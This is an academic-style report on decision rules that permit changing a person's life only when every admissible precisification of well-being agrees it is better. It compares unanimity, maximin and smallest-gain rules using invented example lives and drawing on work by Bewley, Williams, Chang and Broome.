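# Cautious decision rules that act only on determinate improvements in welfare

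## When there is no fact about which life is better

Cautious decision rules are for choosing between options that change how well people's lives go, when there is no fact about which life is better. The strictest rule allows a change only if it is an improvement on every acceptable way of making "well-being" precise. One milder rule selects the option whose least favourable assessment is highest. Another selects the option whose greatest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Supporters of such rules want to keep others out of lives of disputed value. Critics suspect that the rules would permit almost nothing and that they favour whatever life a person already has.

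All of this assumes that there is sometimes no fact about which of two lives is better, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows. The claim comes from the philosophy of vagueness and is easiest to understand using a word unrelated to welfare.

### Vague words

A man of 200 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm is not. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, calls a man of 180 cm a borderline case and says there is no absolute answer to whether he is tall. Measuring him more precisely would not help, since everyone may already know his height to the millimetre. More inquiry can settle some other doubtful cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a boy looks as if he might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible method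 could decide the matter, and the difficulty then lies in the concept of obesity rather than in her instruments. If she chose a cut-off of her own, she would be answering a different question that uses the same word.

Thresholds are only part of the problem. As Égré points out, the usage of words such as "good" or "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities count and how much each one counts. For well-being, vagueness about these weights causes most of the problem.

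A *precisification* (or "sharpening") is one way of making a vague concept exact. "Taller than 179 cm" is a precisification of "tall", and so is "taller than 181 cm". A precisification is *admissible* if neither the meaning of the concept nor the facts rule it out. "Taller than 120 cm" is not admissible for grown men, and neither is a standard that counts a man as tall but not his taller brother. Supervaluationism, a theory that the philosopher Kit Fine worked out in the 1970s, uses precisifications to define truth for vague statements. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every admissible precisification, and determinately false if it is false on every one. If the admissible precisifications disagree, it is *indeterminate*. So "he is tall", said of a man who is 180 cm tall, is indeterminate, while "either he is tall or he is not" is determinately true, even though neither half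 is determinately true on its own.

Critics find this reasoning too clever, because it also makes it determinately true that childhood has an exact last day. Every precisification of "child" ends childhood on some particular day, but supervaluationists do not really believe that there is such a day. This is a problem for a theory of truth. It matters much less for a theory of choice, which needs only the set of admissible precisifications (leaving aside that the set may itself be vague) and can stay neutral about what truth is.

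### Determinately better

Comparisons can be vague in the same way. Let $u_i(A)$ stand for how good life A is for the person who lives it, according to precisification $i$. Then A is *determinately better* than B if and only if

$$u_i(A) > u_i(B) \text{ for every admissible } i.$$

If the inequality holds on some admissible precisifications and fails on others, it is indeterminate whether A is better. A is determinately not better only if the inequality fails on all of them, so A can fail to be determinately better without being determinately not better.

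The definition also distinguishes indeterminacy from a tie. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. By contrast, Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, borrows an example in which neither tea nor coffee tastes better, and a little sugar improves the tea without making it better than the coffee. Her formal model has the same structure as the definition above, with a set of value functions in place of precisifications. Every function ranks sweetened tea above plain tea, but a function that ranks coffee well above plain tea also ranks it above sweetened tea. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and it is the standard evidence that one thing can be neither determinately better than another, nor determinately worse, nor determinately equal to it.

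The way people ordinarily talk about well-being may explain why there is sometimes no fact about which life is better. Philosophers have offered three main ideas of what makes a life go well for the person living it: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, which benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. In familiar lives these mostly go together. A woman who recovers from a long illness feels better, gets what she wanted, and can see her friends again. People can call her better off without deciding how much each of these counts, so they have little occasion to settle how much of one is worth how much of another. This explanation is plausible but not established. It would account for how a concept could work well for centuries and still not determine whether a life is better when pleasure goes up enormously while everything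 else goes down.

Égré gives a more ordinary example of the same thing. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one, and individuals are inconsistent in their own answers. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz argue that the difficulty also arises in ordinary cases, because any plausible conception of well-being has several dimensions, including at least length of life and quality of life. Trade-offs between those two are enough to raise the small improvement argument.

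Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, gives a simple model of the missing exchange rate. He imagines someone choosing between a charity for the arts and a charity for the homeless. If an act scores $x$ on one value and $y$ on the other, its overall value is $wx + (1-w)y$, where $w$ is the weight of the first value against the second. On his account, no fact fixes $w$. Some weights are plainly wrong, in particular 0 and 1, which ignore one of the values. But there is a range somewhere between them in which no weight is determinately right. If one weight in this range favours the arts and another favours the homeless, it is indeterminate which gift is better.

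### Four lives

A small example is enough to test the cautious rules. A person can stay as she is or have one of three interventions. The table gives the value of the resulting life on three precisifications of "well-being".

| Option | Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the status quo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| M, a cure for chronic pain | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| P, engineered mood with some lost capacities | 62 | 56 | 40 |
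| E, permanent engineered bliss | x | 40 | 10 |

Here x is 100 unless another value is given. The numbers are invented. This report assumes a common scale, so that 50 in one column means as much as 50 in another, and examines that assumption later.

M beats S in every column, so M is determinately better than S. P beats S on pleasure and desire but loses on objective goods, and E beats S only on pleasure. P and E are *contested lives*, meaning that some admissible precisifications rank them above the status quo and others rank them below it. M, P and E also have no determinate order among themselves, so only one of the six pairs is determinately ranked, and anyone who has to choose needs a further rule. Small improvements do not settle the contested comparisons. If P rises by a point in each column, to (63, 57, 41), it is determinately better than it was but still contested against S.

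Each column treats a single good as the whole of well-being, which Williams thinks no admissible weighting can do. Adding mixtures to the three columns would change nothing, because if M beats S in all three, it also beats S on every weighted average of them. Removing the pure columns could change the results. On a mixture that gives each good a third of the weight, P scores about 52.7 and beats S, while E scores exactly 50 and ties with it. If every admissible mixture gave objective goods less than 37.5 per cent of the weight, P would be determinately better than S and so no longer contested. The table therefore assumes that quite one-sided views of welfare are admissible, and someone who rejects those views should expect fewer contested lives.

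### Ignorance and parity

Perhaps there is a fact about which of P and S is better, and people are unable to find it. Epistemicism is the view that vagueness is always ignorance of this kind. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, holds that there is an exact day on which childhood ends, and that nobody can know which, because a belief so close to the boundary could be right only by luck. Applied to welfare, the view implies that friendship has a true weight against pleasure, which nobody can know. Many philosophers find it incredible that loose usage could have picked out anything so exact. Epistemicists answer that a word can have an exact boundary without speakers choosing it, since some boundaries may be more natural candidates for the word to refer to than others. That reply has some force for natural kinds, but it is harder to see what would make one exchange rate between bliss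 and knowledge a more natural candidate than another.

In real decisions, ignorance and indeterminacy usually occur together. Doctors may not know how much memory the treatment behind P would destroy, but they could find out by running a trial. Even then, there might be no answer to whether the memory loss outweighs the better mood, and a larger trial would not provide one.

Another rival view grants that there is a definite truth about such pairs but denies that it is "better", "worse" or "equal". In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that two things can also be *on a par*, a fourth positive relation of value. Part of her case is a chain of small steps. A very bad novelist is clearly worse than a good poet, so the two are comparable. Improving the novelist slightly in one respect surely cannot make them incomparable. Enough of these improvements produce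 a good novelist who is still comparable with the poet, although neither is better and they are not equal. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument trades on the vagueness of "comparable". The worry is natural because the same style of argument would show that a single grain is a heap, by taking grains one at a time from a heap of ten thousand.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and reject any fourth relation. They argue that if it makes sense to ask how good each of two things is, then one of them is at least as good as the other. This fits the table well, because each column ranks every pair of lives and only the choice of column is open. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) have answered one group of their arguments, which rests on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good, so incomparability has not yet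 been ruled out.

### Broome and Chang on hard comparisons

John Broome, in a chapter of the 2022 collection that Andersson and Herlitz edited, argues that hard comparisons of value are just vague ones. His main case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. On Broome's view, as the prospects of leaving gradually improve, leaving goes from definitely worse than staying, through a zone of borderline cases, to definitely better. Broome once thought he could prove that this zone can contain only vagueness. His "collapsing principle" was that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now concedes a counterexample from Luke Elson, who as a tourist prefers large countries to all others and does not otherwise care about size. For him, Ireland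 is definitely not better than France, and it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. But France is only borderline large, so it is not definitely better either. Broome therefore relies on other considerations, one of which is gradation. Within the borderline zone, each improvement brings leaving closer to being better than staying, as it intuitively should. If leaving were instead definitely neither better nor worse than staying, nor equal to it, throughout the zone, those improvements would seem to make no difference to the comparison.

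Chang, in the same collection, denies that vagueness can explain why such choices are hard. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, a stipulation settles the question. But if someone who cannot rank a career in banking against one in interior design stipulates that banking is better, the question of how the careers compare stays as open as before. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder". She does not think it is due to high stakes, because a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled that question either. She also objects that the vagueness view is too strict. On that view, people make a mistake when they change course in life and end up with something worse than they could have had, whereas Chang thinks that hard choices leave people free to do this.

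The argument from remainder is weaker than it looks. If the mother who announces her own cut-off for obesity has changed the subject, then stipulation does not close the question in ordinary vague cases either; people just rarely care. Williams constructs a case in which they would. Alpha is about to enter a machine from which Omega will emerge, and it will be indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha may take a holiday now in return for hard labour that Omega must do later. The bargain is fine if Alpha is Omega and repugnant if she is not. The indeterminacy here concerns personal identity, not the weight of one value against another, yet Alpha could hardly put her mind at rest by stipulating that Omega counts as her. Chang's point about changing course is harder to answer, since it depends on whether such a series of choices is a mistake at all.

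Schoenfield uses sets of value functions to represent parity, so both sides could accept the table and disagree about its meaning. The disagreement matters in practice for the cautious rules. If P and S are on a par, then P is definitely not worse than S, so moving a person from S to P definitely does not make her worse off. If Broome is right, that conclusion is not definitely true, because on one admissible precisification she loses ten points.

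## Changing things only when every precisification agrees

The *unanimity rule* prevents that ten-point loss by allowing a change from the status quo only when the new option is determinately better, meaning better on every admissible precisification. Among the four lives, only M (the cure for chronic pain) qualifies. P (engineered mood) and E (engineered bliss) are better on some admissible precisifications but not on others, and this would remain true of E however high its pleasure score rose.

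The rule needs very little measurement because it uses only the order of the lives within each column. Multiplying the whole pleasure column by a thousand would not change the result. It also doesn't matter whether 50 in one column means as much as 50 in another.

Taken literally, though, the definition is too strict. Suppose an option would raise pleasure to 55 and leave the other two columns at 50. It is no worse than S on any precisification, yet it is not determinately better, because it only ties with S on two of them. The obvious fix is to require that an option be at least as good on every admissible precisification and better on at least one. Dropping the one-sided precisifications would also work, since any mixture that gives pleasure some weight ranks the new option above S.

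### Three versions of the rule

The definition compares each option with the status quo but leaves open how to compare the options with each other. The method used for that second comparison can greatly affect what the rule permits.

The *simple* version lets a person move to any option that is determinately better than the status quo. The *undominated* version also requires that no other available option be determinately better than the one she moves to. The *outright-winner* version lets her move only to an option that is determinately better than every alternative, including the status quo. Under all three, she stays where she is if no option qualifies.

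Two more options help distinguish the versions: H, a milder painkiller worth (52, 51, 51), and N, a treatment for insomnia worth (60, 52, 51). The table shows which options each version permits from different menus when S is the status quo.

| Available options | Simple | Undominated | Outright winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, M | M | M | M |
| S, H, M | H or M | M | M |
| S, M, N | M or N | M or N | S |
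| S, M, P, E | M | M | S |

The second row shows a flaw in the simple version, which permits the milder painkiller (H) even though the full cure is available and better on every count. The undominated version rules out H, but with a finite list of options, some option still qualifies whenever one does under the simple version. This is because "better on every precisification" is transitive, so whatever beats H also beats S.

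In the last row, M is determinately better than S but not than P or E, so the outright-winner version leaves the person in chronic pain. If P and E were not options, she could have the cure. It is hard to see why she should go without treatment just because two lives that nobody is going to choose are available.

This version would make more sense if P's value were merely unknown, since it could then be worth waiting for evidence that might show which option was best. When the comparison is indeterminate, there is no such evidence to wait for.

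### When several improvements qualify

In the third row of the table, M and N both beat S, but neither beats the other, since N is better for pleasure and M is better for desire and objective goods. M and N are not tied, because giving N an extra point in every column would still not make it beat M. Both the simple and undominated versions of the rule permit either treatment and give no help in choosing between them.

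This gap is fairly harmless, because both treatments are determinate improvements and the patient could simply pick one. But it makes the outcome depend on history. If the accepted option becomes the new status quo, someone who hears about N first can take it, and M is then a contested alternative to the life she has. The reverse happens to someone who hears about M first. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) regard the previously selected option as a plausible reference point in successive choices, provided it is still feasible. With that reference point, two people with the same starting life and the same admissible precisifications can settle in different lives, and neither has a reason under the rule to switch.

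### Bewley's inertia assumption

Economists developed this kind of rule for uncertainty rather than for welfare. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, started from Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. (The paper had circulated since 1986.) Standard theory assumes that a rational person can rank any two gambles. Bewley dropped that assumption and kept most of the others. He showed that such a person behaves as if she had a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers gamble $x$ to gamble $y$ if and only if

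$$E_\pi[x] > E_\pi[y] \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5, and a ticket is worth a dollar if it rains. She will buy the ticket only for less than 30 cents and sell it only for more than 50 cents. At prices in between, she prefers neither the ticket nor the money.

Bewley credits the ranking itself to Robert Aumann and several statisticians. He added the *inertia assumption*, under which a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it. Among the four lives, this assumption rules out P and E. If people only had to avoid options that another option beats on every precisification, S would be eliminated because M beats it, but M, P and E would all be permissible.

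Bewley acknowledges that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality". He calls it an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and says it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable with the starting position. He argues that inertia keeps people from trading in circles at a loss, but that argument is about series of choices. For a single choice between S and P, his theory gives no reason to consider moving a mistake.

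The theory applies to welfare if we treat each good as a "state", a life's score on that good as the payoff in that state, and the good's weight as the state's probability. The set of probability distributions then becomes a set of admissible weightings, and the expected value of a gamble becomes the weighted average score of a life. The gap between buying and selling prices also carries over. Suppose only pleasure and objective goods matter, and the admissible weights for objective goods run from 0.3 to 0.5. Giving up ten points of objective goods is then a determinate improvement only if it brings more than ten points of pleasure. Gaining ten points of objective goods is a determinate improvement only if it means giving up less than about 4.3 points of pleasure. The rule therefore forbids trading ten points of objective goods for seven of pleasure, and also forbids the reverse trade, so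 the person keeps whichever life she has now.

Bewley's assumptions also imply that every state has a positive probability. The welfare counterpart, which Williams also accepts, is that every good has some weight. This rules out the three pure columns, so the earlier example of a gain in pleasure with no loss of any other good counts as an improvement without any special amendment.

The translation is less secure in other respects. A gamble eventually pays out, and further evidence can narrow a set of probabilities in the meantime, but neither happens with precisifications. The concept of well-being also doesn't require weighted averages. A good life might need some minimum of every good, for example. This is no problem for the unanimity rule, which works for any set of rankings, but it means that Bewley's theorem cannot simply be carried over to welfare.

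The two theories differ most in their purpose. Bewley proposed inertia partly because it helps explain economic behaviour, such as why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other and why some insurance markets do not exist. Such facts give a doctor no reason to withhold P when its benefit is unclear. She is deciding about someone else's life, whereas an investor who turns down an unclear opportunity leaves his own money where it was.

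Bewley has trouble defining the status quo even within his own theory. If people chose a complete plan for life at the outset, inertia would have no role. His strictest answer applies only when an option appears that a person had given no chance of appearing. She then drops her existing plan only for a better one. He also allows for new options that people foresee, and proves that a person can then show inertia without choosing a dominated plan, provided that the new choices are suitably independent of the rest of her affairs. His loosest answer, which he thinks is probably the one to use in practice, is that people make rough plans and abandon them only for an improvement.

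An example of his shows what can go wrong with the loose answer. A woman will earn either 3 or 5 later and can borrow against it now without interest. She puts the probability of the low income between one sixth and one third. Borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan if she ignores the possibility of being offered insurance. Someone then offers her insurance that pays two units if her income is low for every one she gives up if it is high. She declines because, at a probability of one sixth, the insurance lowers her expected utility. Yet a plan to borrow slightly more, and to buy a little insurance if someone offered it, would have been better on every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was. Because of inertia, she is stuck with a plan she made without considering the insurance she now refuses.

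A similar worry applies to the person at S, who presumably arranged her life without P in mind. Whether such a starting point deserves its role is a separate question from how the rule works.

### The status quo as a constraint

Later economists turned inertia into explicit models of choice. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory that allows for a bias towards the current situation and includes standard rational choice as a special case. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, describe a person who has a utility function $U$ and, for each possible status quo $s$, a set $Q(s)$ of options that are "appealing from the perspective of" $s$. From a menu $X$ that contains $s$, she chooses whatever maximizes $U$ within that set:

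$$c(X, s) = \arg\max_{a \in X \cap Q(s)} U(a).$$

If she has no status quo, she maximizes $U$ over the whole menu. In the general model the sets $Q(s)$ can be almost anything. The connection with unanimity comes from the stronger assumption that if she would choose an option when it is not the status quo, she would choose only that option when it is. Given that assumption, an option other than $s$ is in $Q(s)$ only if it dominates $s$ on some collection of criteria.

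Suppose the three precisifications are the criteria and $U$ is the pleasure score. With no status quo, this person would choose E, which scores 100. If she starts at S, only S and M are in her constraint set, so she chooses M. If N is also available, she chooses N. The model therefore decides between M and N, which the unanimity rule does not, because the criteria determine which changes she may consider and $U$ picks among them.

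If $U$ is just one of the admissible precisifications of welfare, choosing it over the others is arbitrary, because no fact justifies the choice. The effect is limited, since $U$ never moves anyone to a life on which the precisifications disagree. Still, it seems better to let $U$ stand for something other than welfare, such as cost or the patient's own wishes.

Masatlioglu and Ok also assume that a sufficiently bad status quo is irrelevant to the final choice. In their example, someone who must choose between a job in Boston and a job in San Diego, and who will be homeless if she declines both, should choose as if homelessness were not an option. Something similar happens with the four lives if a person's present life scores 5 in every column. M, P and E all beat it on every precisification, so all three are in her constraint set, and if $U$ is the pleasure score she ends up with E. The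 rule forbids this life of engineered bliss for someone at S, but it is a determinate improvement for her. How much the rule protects people from contested lives therefore depends on how well off they already are.

These economists were mainly trying to describe behaviour. They cite, for example, an experiment by Jack Knetsch in which almost half of the participants chose one of two ordinary goods when they had neither, but around 90 per cent kept that good when the experimenters had given it to them beforehand. Results like this suggest that many people follow something like the unanimity rule, but they don't show that people should follow it.

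Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, does not use the second ranking. His decision-maker has one preference relation, which may leave many pairs unranked. She gives up the status quo only for an option that she prefers to it and that no other available option beats. This is the undominated version of the unanimity rule, for an arbitrary preference relation. When M and N both qualify, either can be chosen, and the model has no rule for picking between them.

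Gerasimou requires only that the relation contain no cycles, which is weaker than transitivity. He says that the status quo is then kept only if no option is preferred to it. That is true of rankings by unanimity, but it does not follow from the absence of cycles alone. Someone might prefer A to the status quo S, and B to A, without preferring B to S. A would be ruled out because she prefers B to it, and B because she does not prefer it to S, so she would keep S even though she prefers A.

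Gerasimou's model also covers choices without a *specific* status quo, meaning one of the same kind as the alternatives. A woman who could swap her insurance policy for another has a specific status quo, but a woman with no insurance who is looking at three policies does not. In the second case, he proposes that she choose an option that beats at least one other and is beaten by none, and postpone the decision if there is no such option. With only M, P and E available, the rule says to postpone, because no pair is ranked. If S is added as an ordinary option, M becomes choosable because it beats S. Experiments by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found a similar effect. Adding an inferior option made people more likely to choose the option that beat it, especially when they were free to choose nothing. This pattern seems strange as advice about welfare, because adding S neither makes M a better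 life nor gives it a determinate advantage over P.

The distinction between the two kinds of status quo also matters for the outright-winner version. Gerasimou discusses a model, from his work with Miguel Costa-Gomes and Carlos Cueva, in which people choose a most preferred option if there is one and otherwise defer. He argues that this behaviour is not inconsistent, because a person who defers is unable to compare the options and does not prefer "nothing" to them. That seems right for the woman who has not yet bought any insurance, but the defence does not help someone at S, because S is itself a life and M is determinately better than it.

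### Unanimity among choices

So far the rankings have come from ways of making "well-being" exact. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply the same idea to a person's own conflicting choices. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, which becomes difficult when someone chooses differently depending on how a shop presents the goods or which option carries the label "status quo". Bernheim and Rangel call such features *ancillary conditions*. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where $X$ is the set of available options and $d$ is the ancillary condition. Let $C(X, d)$ be what the person is willing to choose there. Then $x$ is *unambiguously chosen over* $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if and only if

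$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every relevant } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

In words, she never chooses $y$ when she could have $x$.

In one special case this is the definition of "determinately better", apart from the labels. Suppose that any set of options can occur under any condition, and that under each condition $d$ the person consistently maximizes some utility function $u_d$. Bernheim and Rangel prove that $x\,P^*\,y$ then holds if and only if $u_d(x) > u_d(y)$ for every $d$. If a patient followed the pleasure column after one kind of conversation with her doctor, the desire column after another and the objective-goods column after a third, she would choose M over S every time. She would choose P over S after two of the conversations and S over P after the remaining one, so neither P nor S would be unambiguously chosen over the other.

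Outside that case the two ideas can differ. Imagine someone who picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a when all three are available. She never chooses b when a is available, or c when b is available, but she chooses c from {a, c}. So $P^*$ need not be transitive, unlike a ranking by unanimous precisifications. Bernheim and Rangel prove that $P^*$ never forms a cycle, so every finite set contains an option that no other option beats.

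In another of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Either option could be best for her, since she chooses each in some situation, so the criterion rules out neither. But the conflict may come from her being overwhelmed by thirty flavours rather than from any vagueness in what is good for her. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst exclude some choice situations as irrelevant to welfare. This plays the same role as deciding which precisifications are admissible, and is just as open to dispute. The criterion can rank more options as more situations are excluded, and may rank very few if none are, a problem that a later result by Michael Mandler makes precise.

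Bernheim and Rangel prefer to base welfare judgments closely on choices. In a footnote, they contrast their approach with that of Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman, who explain inconsistent choices as compromises between several preference relations that a person holds at once. Green and Hojman judge welfare by unanimity among those relations, which is closer in spirit to using precisifications. Bernheim and Rangel object that this approach does not generally agree with standard welfare economics even when people choose consistently.

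Their ranking does not favor the starting point. If $P^*$ does not rank P and S, then moving someone from S to P is not an improvement, and neither is moving her back. They list being labelled the status quo among the conditions that a planner should ignore when evaluating options. If someone keeps a mug when she starts with the mug, and a chocolate bar when she starts with the chocolate, their ranking places neither above the other. A unanimity rule built on their ranking would again favor the starting point.

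### The bower bird

All of these models rest on the assumption that caution means requiring agreement. An example in *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) shows that whether it does depends partly on the theory of vagueness behind the rule. For a bower bird, the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it. At present there are $N$ clearly blue objects and no borderline ones. The bird can peck to the right, which creates one more clearly blue object, peck to the left, which creates two borderline blue objects, or do nothing.

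Suppose the two borderline objects have the same shade, so that any precisification of "blue" includes both or neither. Pecking right is worth $N+1$ on every precisification, while pecking left is worth $N+2$ on some and $N$ on the others. Pecking right is therefore determinately better than doing nothing, but pecking left sometimes only ties with doing nothing, so the simple and undominated versions both favour pecking right. If the rule tolerates ties, both pecks qualify, because pecking left never leaves the bird worse off than doing nothing. On the version that requires an outright winner, the bird does nothing, because pecking right does not beat pecking left on every precisification.

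Williams then changes the wording slightly, from counting the things that are blue to counting the things of which it is *true* that they are blue. In classical logic this makes no difference, since "it is true that this is blue" and "this is blue" are equivalent. On some theories of vagueness they are not equivalent, and the bird's best choice then depends on the theory.

| Status of "this is blue" for a borderline object | Value of pecking left | Best choice |
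|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | $N$ | Right |
| Both true and false | $N+2$ | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | $N+1.2$ | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | $N+0.8$ | Right |

For the degree theory, Williams adds up the degrees to which the objects are blue. On every row, a definite recommendation replaces the indeterminacy about what the bird should do. This recommendation is cautious on some theories but not on others.

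The same precisifications can generate all of these theories. A statement can count as true if it holds on all precisifications, as true if it holds on at least one, or as true to a degree that increases as it holds on more of them. Suppose a policy permits changing someone's life only if it is true that the change would be an improvement. If truth requires all the precisifications, the policy is the unanimity rule, and from S it permits only M. If truth requires just one, it also permits P and E. If truth comes in degrees and the three columns count equally, "P is an improvement on S" is true to degree two thirds and "E is an improvement on S" to degree one third, so the policy also needs a threshold for how true such a statement must be.

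A person who thinks that borderline claims are both true and false could restore caution by rewording the rule again, so that she refuses any change if it is true that the change is *not* an improvement. That would exclude P and E, but her caution would come from the wording she chose rather than from her theory of truth. Williams does not claim that value must follow the "true that" wording. He also doubts that the device extends naturally to cases where it is indeterminate how to weigh different goods against each other, as it is with P and E.

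The device is not available on the view Williams himself develops, which he calls classical supervaluationism. On this view, to be true is to be true on the one correct precisification, and it is indeterminate which precisification is correct. "It is true that P is better than S" is therefore exactly as indeterminate as "P is better than S", and counting what is truly blue gives the same indeterminate total as counting what is blue. Someone who holds this view can still follow the unanimity rule, but she has to adopt it as a separate principle about determinacy, much as Bewley adds inertia to a theory of rational preference that does not require it.

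## Choosing the option with the best worst assessment

The unanimity rule leaves M (the cure for chronic pain) and N (the treatment for insomnia) unranked, because each beats the other on some precisification. *Maximin over precisifications* ranks every pair of lives. It scores each life by the lowest value that life has on any admissible precisification, and selects the life with the highest score:

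$$\max_A \min_i u_i(A).$$

The lowest values are 50 for S (the status quo), 52 for M, 40 for P (engineered mood with some lost capacities) and 10 for E (engineered bliss). M ranks first, as it did under unanimity. Maximin also ranks M above N, whose lowest value is 51. Raising E's pleasure score would not change its ranking, since its lowest value comes from the objective-goods column.

On these numbers, maximin looks like the unanimity rule extended to the cases that rule leaves undecided. But unlike unanimity, it requires 50 in one column to mean as much as 50 in another.

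### Comparing levels across precisifications

Suppose we add 20 to every value in the objective-goods column. That precisification still ranks the lives in the same order, with the same distances between them, so the unanimity rule gives the same verdicts as before. But maximin now chooses P. If we instead subtract 60 from every pleasure value in the original table, maximin chooses E. The table gives each life's lowest value in the three cases.

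| Option | Original values | 20 added to objective goods | 60 subtracted from pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| M | 52 | 54 | −5 |
| P | 40 | 56 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Choice | M | P | E |

In the second case, P loses ten points of objective goods compared with S, as before. But the numbers in the objective-goods column are now so high that P's lowest value comes from the desire column instead, so the ten-point loss no longer affects the choice. Any addition of more than 14 points makes maximin choose P over M. In the third case, pleasure supplies the lowest value for S, M and P, so maximin works almost like hedonism and picks the life of permanent bliss.

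To rule out these changes, someone would have to defend claims such as "S is exactly as good a life according to hedonism as it is according to the objective-goods view". Two people could agree on how each view ranks lives, and on how large the differences are, and still have no idea how to settle such a claim. They could fix a zero by convention, for example at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. This might work if every precisification had such a point, but the size of a unit in each column would still be open. Treating the location of zero as vague too, and admitting every location, would be worse, because every life would then have an arbitrarily low value on some precisification and maximin could not rank anything.

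Maximin also ignores where a person starts, which is a problem even if the common scale is sound. Suppose a person's present life is worth (60, 50, 30), in the same order of columns, and she could switch to one worth (45, 45, 40). Maximin recommends the switch because the new life has the higher minimum, although she would lose 15 points on pleasure and 5 on desire. The new life is contested, and two of the three precisifications rank it below her present one. A rule for avoiding low assessments can therefore recommend a move that a rule for keeping people out of contested lives would forbid.

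### The smallest gain over the status quo

Both problems have the same repair, which is to score each life by its smallest gain over S:

$$\max_A \min_i \left[u_i(A) - u_i(S)\right].$$

M gains 5, 4 and 2 points over S, so its score is 2. P scores −10 and E scores −40. Adding 20 to the objective-goods column now makes no difference, because the 20 points appear in both terms and cancel. S always scores zero, so as long as S is available, the rule never chooses a life that loses on any precisification, and the person whose life is worth (60, 50, 30) stays where she is.

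If the list of precisifications is finite and the undominated version of the unanimity rule permits at least one option, the smallest-gain rule selects an option that version permits. It selects M over N, whose smallest gain is 1. So it fills one of the unanimity rule's gaps without weakening the protection against contested lives.

That extra guidance has a price. Suppose we divide the pleasure column by ten, which again changes no ranking within it. M's gains become 0.5, 4 and 2, N's become 1, 2 and 1, and N wins. Ranking gains requires comparable units, a requirement that minimax regret shares. The damage is limited here, since a bad choice of units can only send someone to the wrong determinate improvement. The rules differ in what they leave open:

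| Rule | Changes in the numbers that never affect the choice |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any change that keeps the order of lives within each column |
| Maximin | Any order-preserving change, provided every column undergoes the same one |
| Smallest gain | Adding a different constant to each column, or multiplying all columns by the same positive number |

### From unanimity to the worst case

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give an argument, starting from unanimity, for deciding by the lowest assessment rather than the average or the highest. They describe a decision-maker who is uncertain about probabilities and has two rankings. The first contains only preferences she could convince other people are right, and it may leave many pairs of options unranked. The second contains the preferences she acts on, which only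 have to be ones that nobody can convince her are wrong. It must rank every pair, because she eventually has to choose.

Under fairly standard assumptions, the first ranking is a version of Bewley's, in which $f$ is at least as good as $g$ only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution in some set. Two further axioms connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that if $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in the first ranking, it is also at least as good in the second. *Caution* applies when $g$ is uncertain and $f$ is constant, meaning that the outcome of $f$ does not depend on how the uncertainty turns out. It requires that if $g$ is not at least as good as $f$ in the first ranking, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in the second.

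Translating this into lives shows how it leads to the worst case. A constant life has the same value $k$ on every precisification. We can compare such a life with P, which is worth (62, 56, 40).

- If $k$ is 40 or less, P is at least as good on every precisification, so by Consistency P is at least as good in the second ranking.
- If $k$ is above 40, P falls short on objective goods, so by Caution the constant life is at least as good as P.

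The switch happens at exactly 40. If the second ranking has no jumps, P must be equal in value to a constant life worth 40, which is P's lowest value. The same reasoning applies to every other life, so comparing two lives means comparing their lowest values.

Nearly all the pessimism in this argument comes from Caution. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation but call Caution "a much more demanding assumption". They acknowledge the common complaint that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable, and mention ways to soften the result. For example, the second ranking could use only some of the distributions that the first one uses. In the case of welfare, someone could require all admissible precisifications to agree before she claims that a life is better, but guard against only the more plausible ones when she acts. That position is coherent,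 though she would need to explain what makes one admissible precisification more plausible than another.

When a comparison is unclear, Bewley's inertia assumption favours the status quo, whereas Caution favours the constant option. In the original table, the status quo, S, is also the constant option, because it is worth 50 in every column. After we add 20 to the objective-goods column, S is worth (50, 50, 70), so Caution no longer favours it. This is why maximin could move the person to P. If we measure every life by its gain over S, then S is worth zero in every column and is constant again, whatever scale we started with. The argument from Caution, applied to gains, therefore supports the smallest-gain rule.

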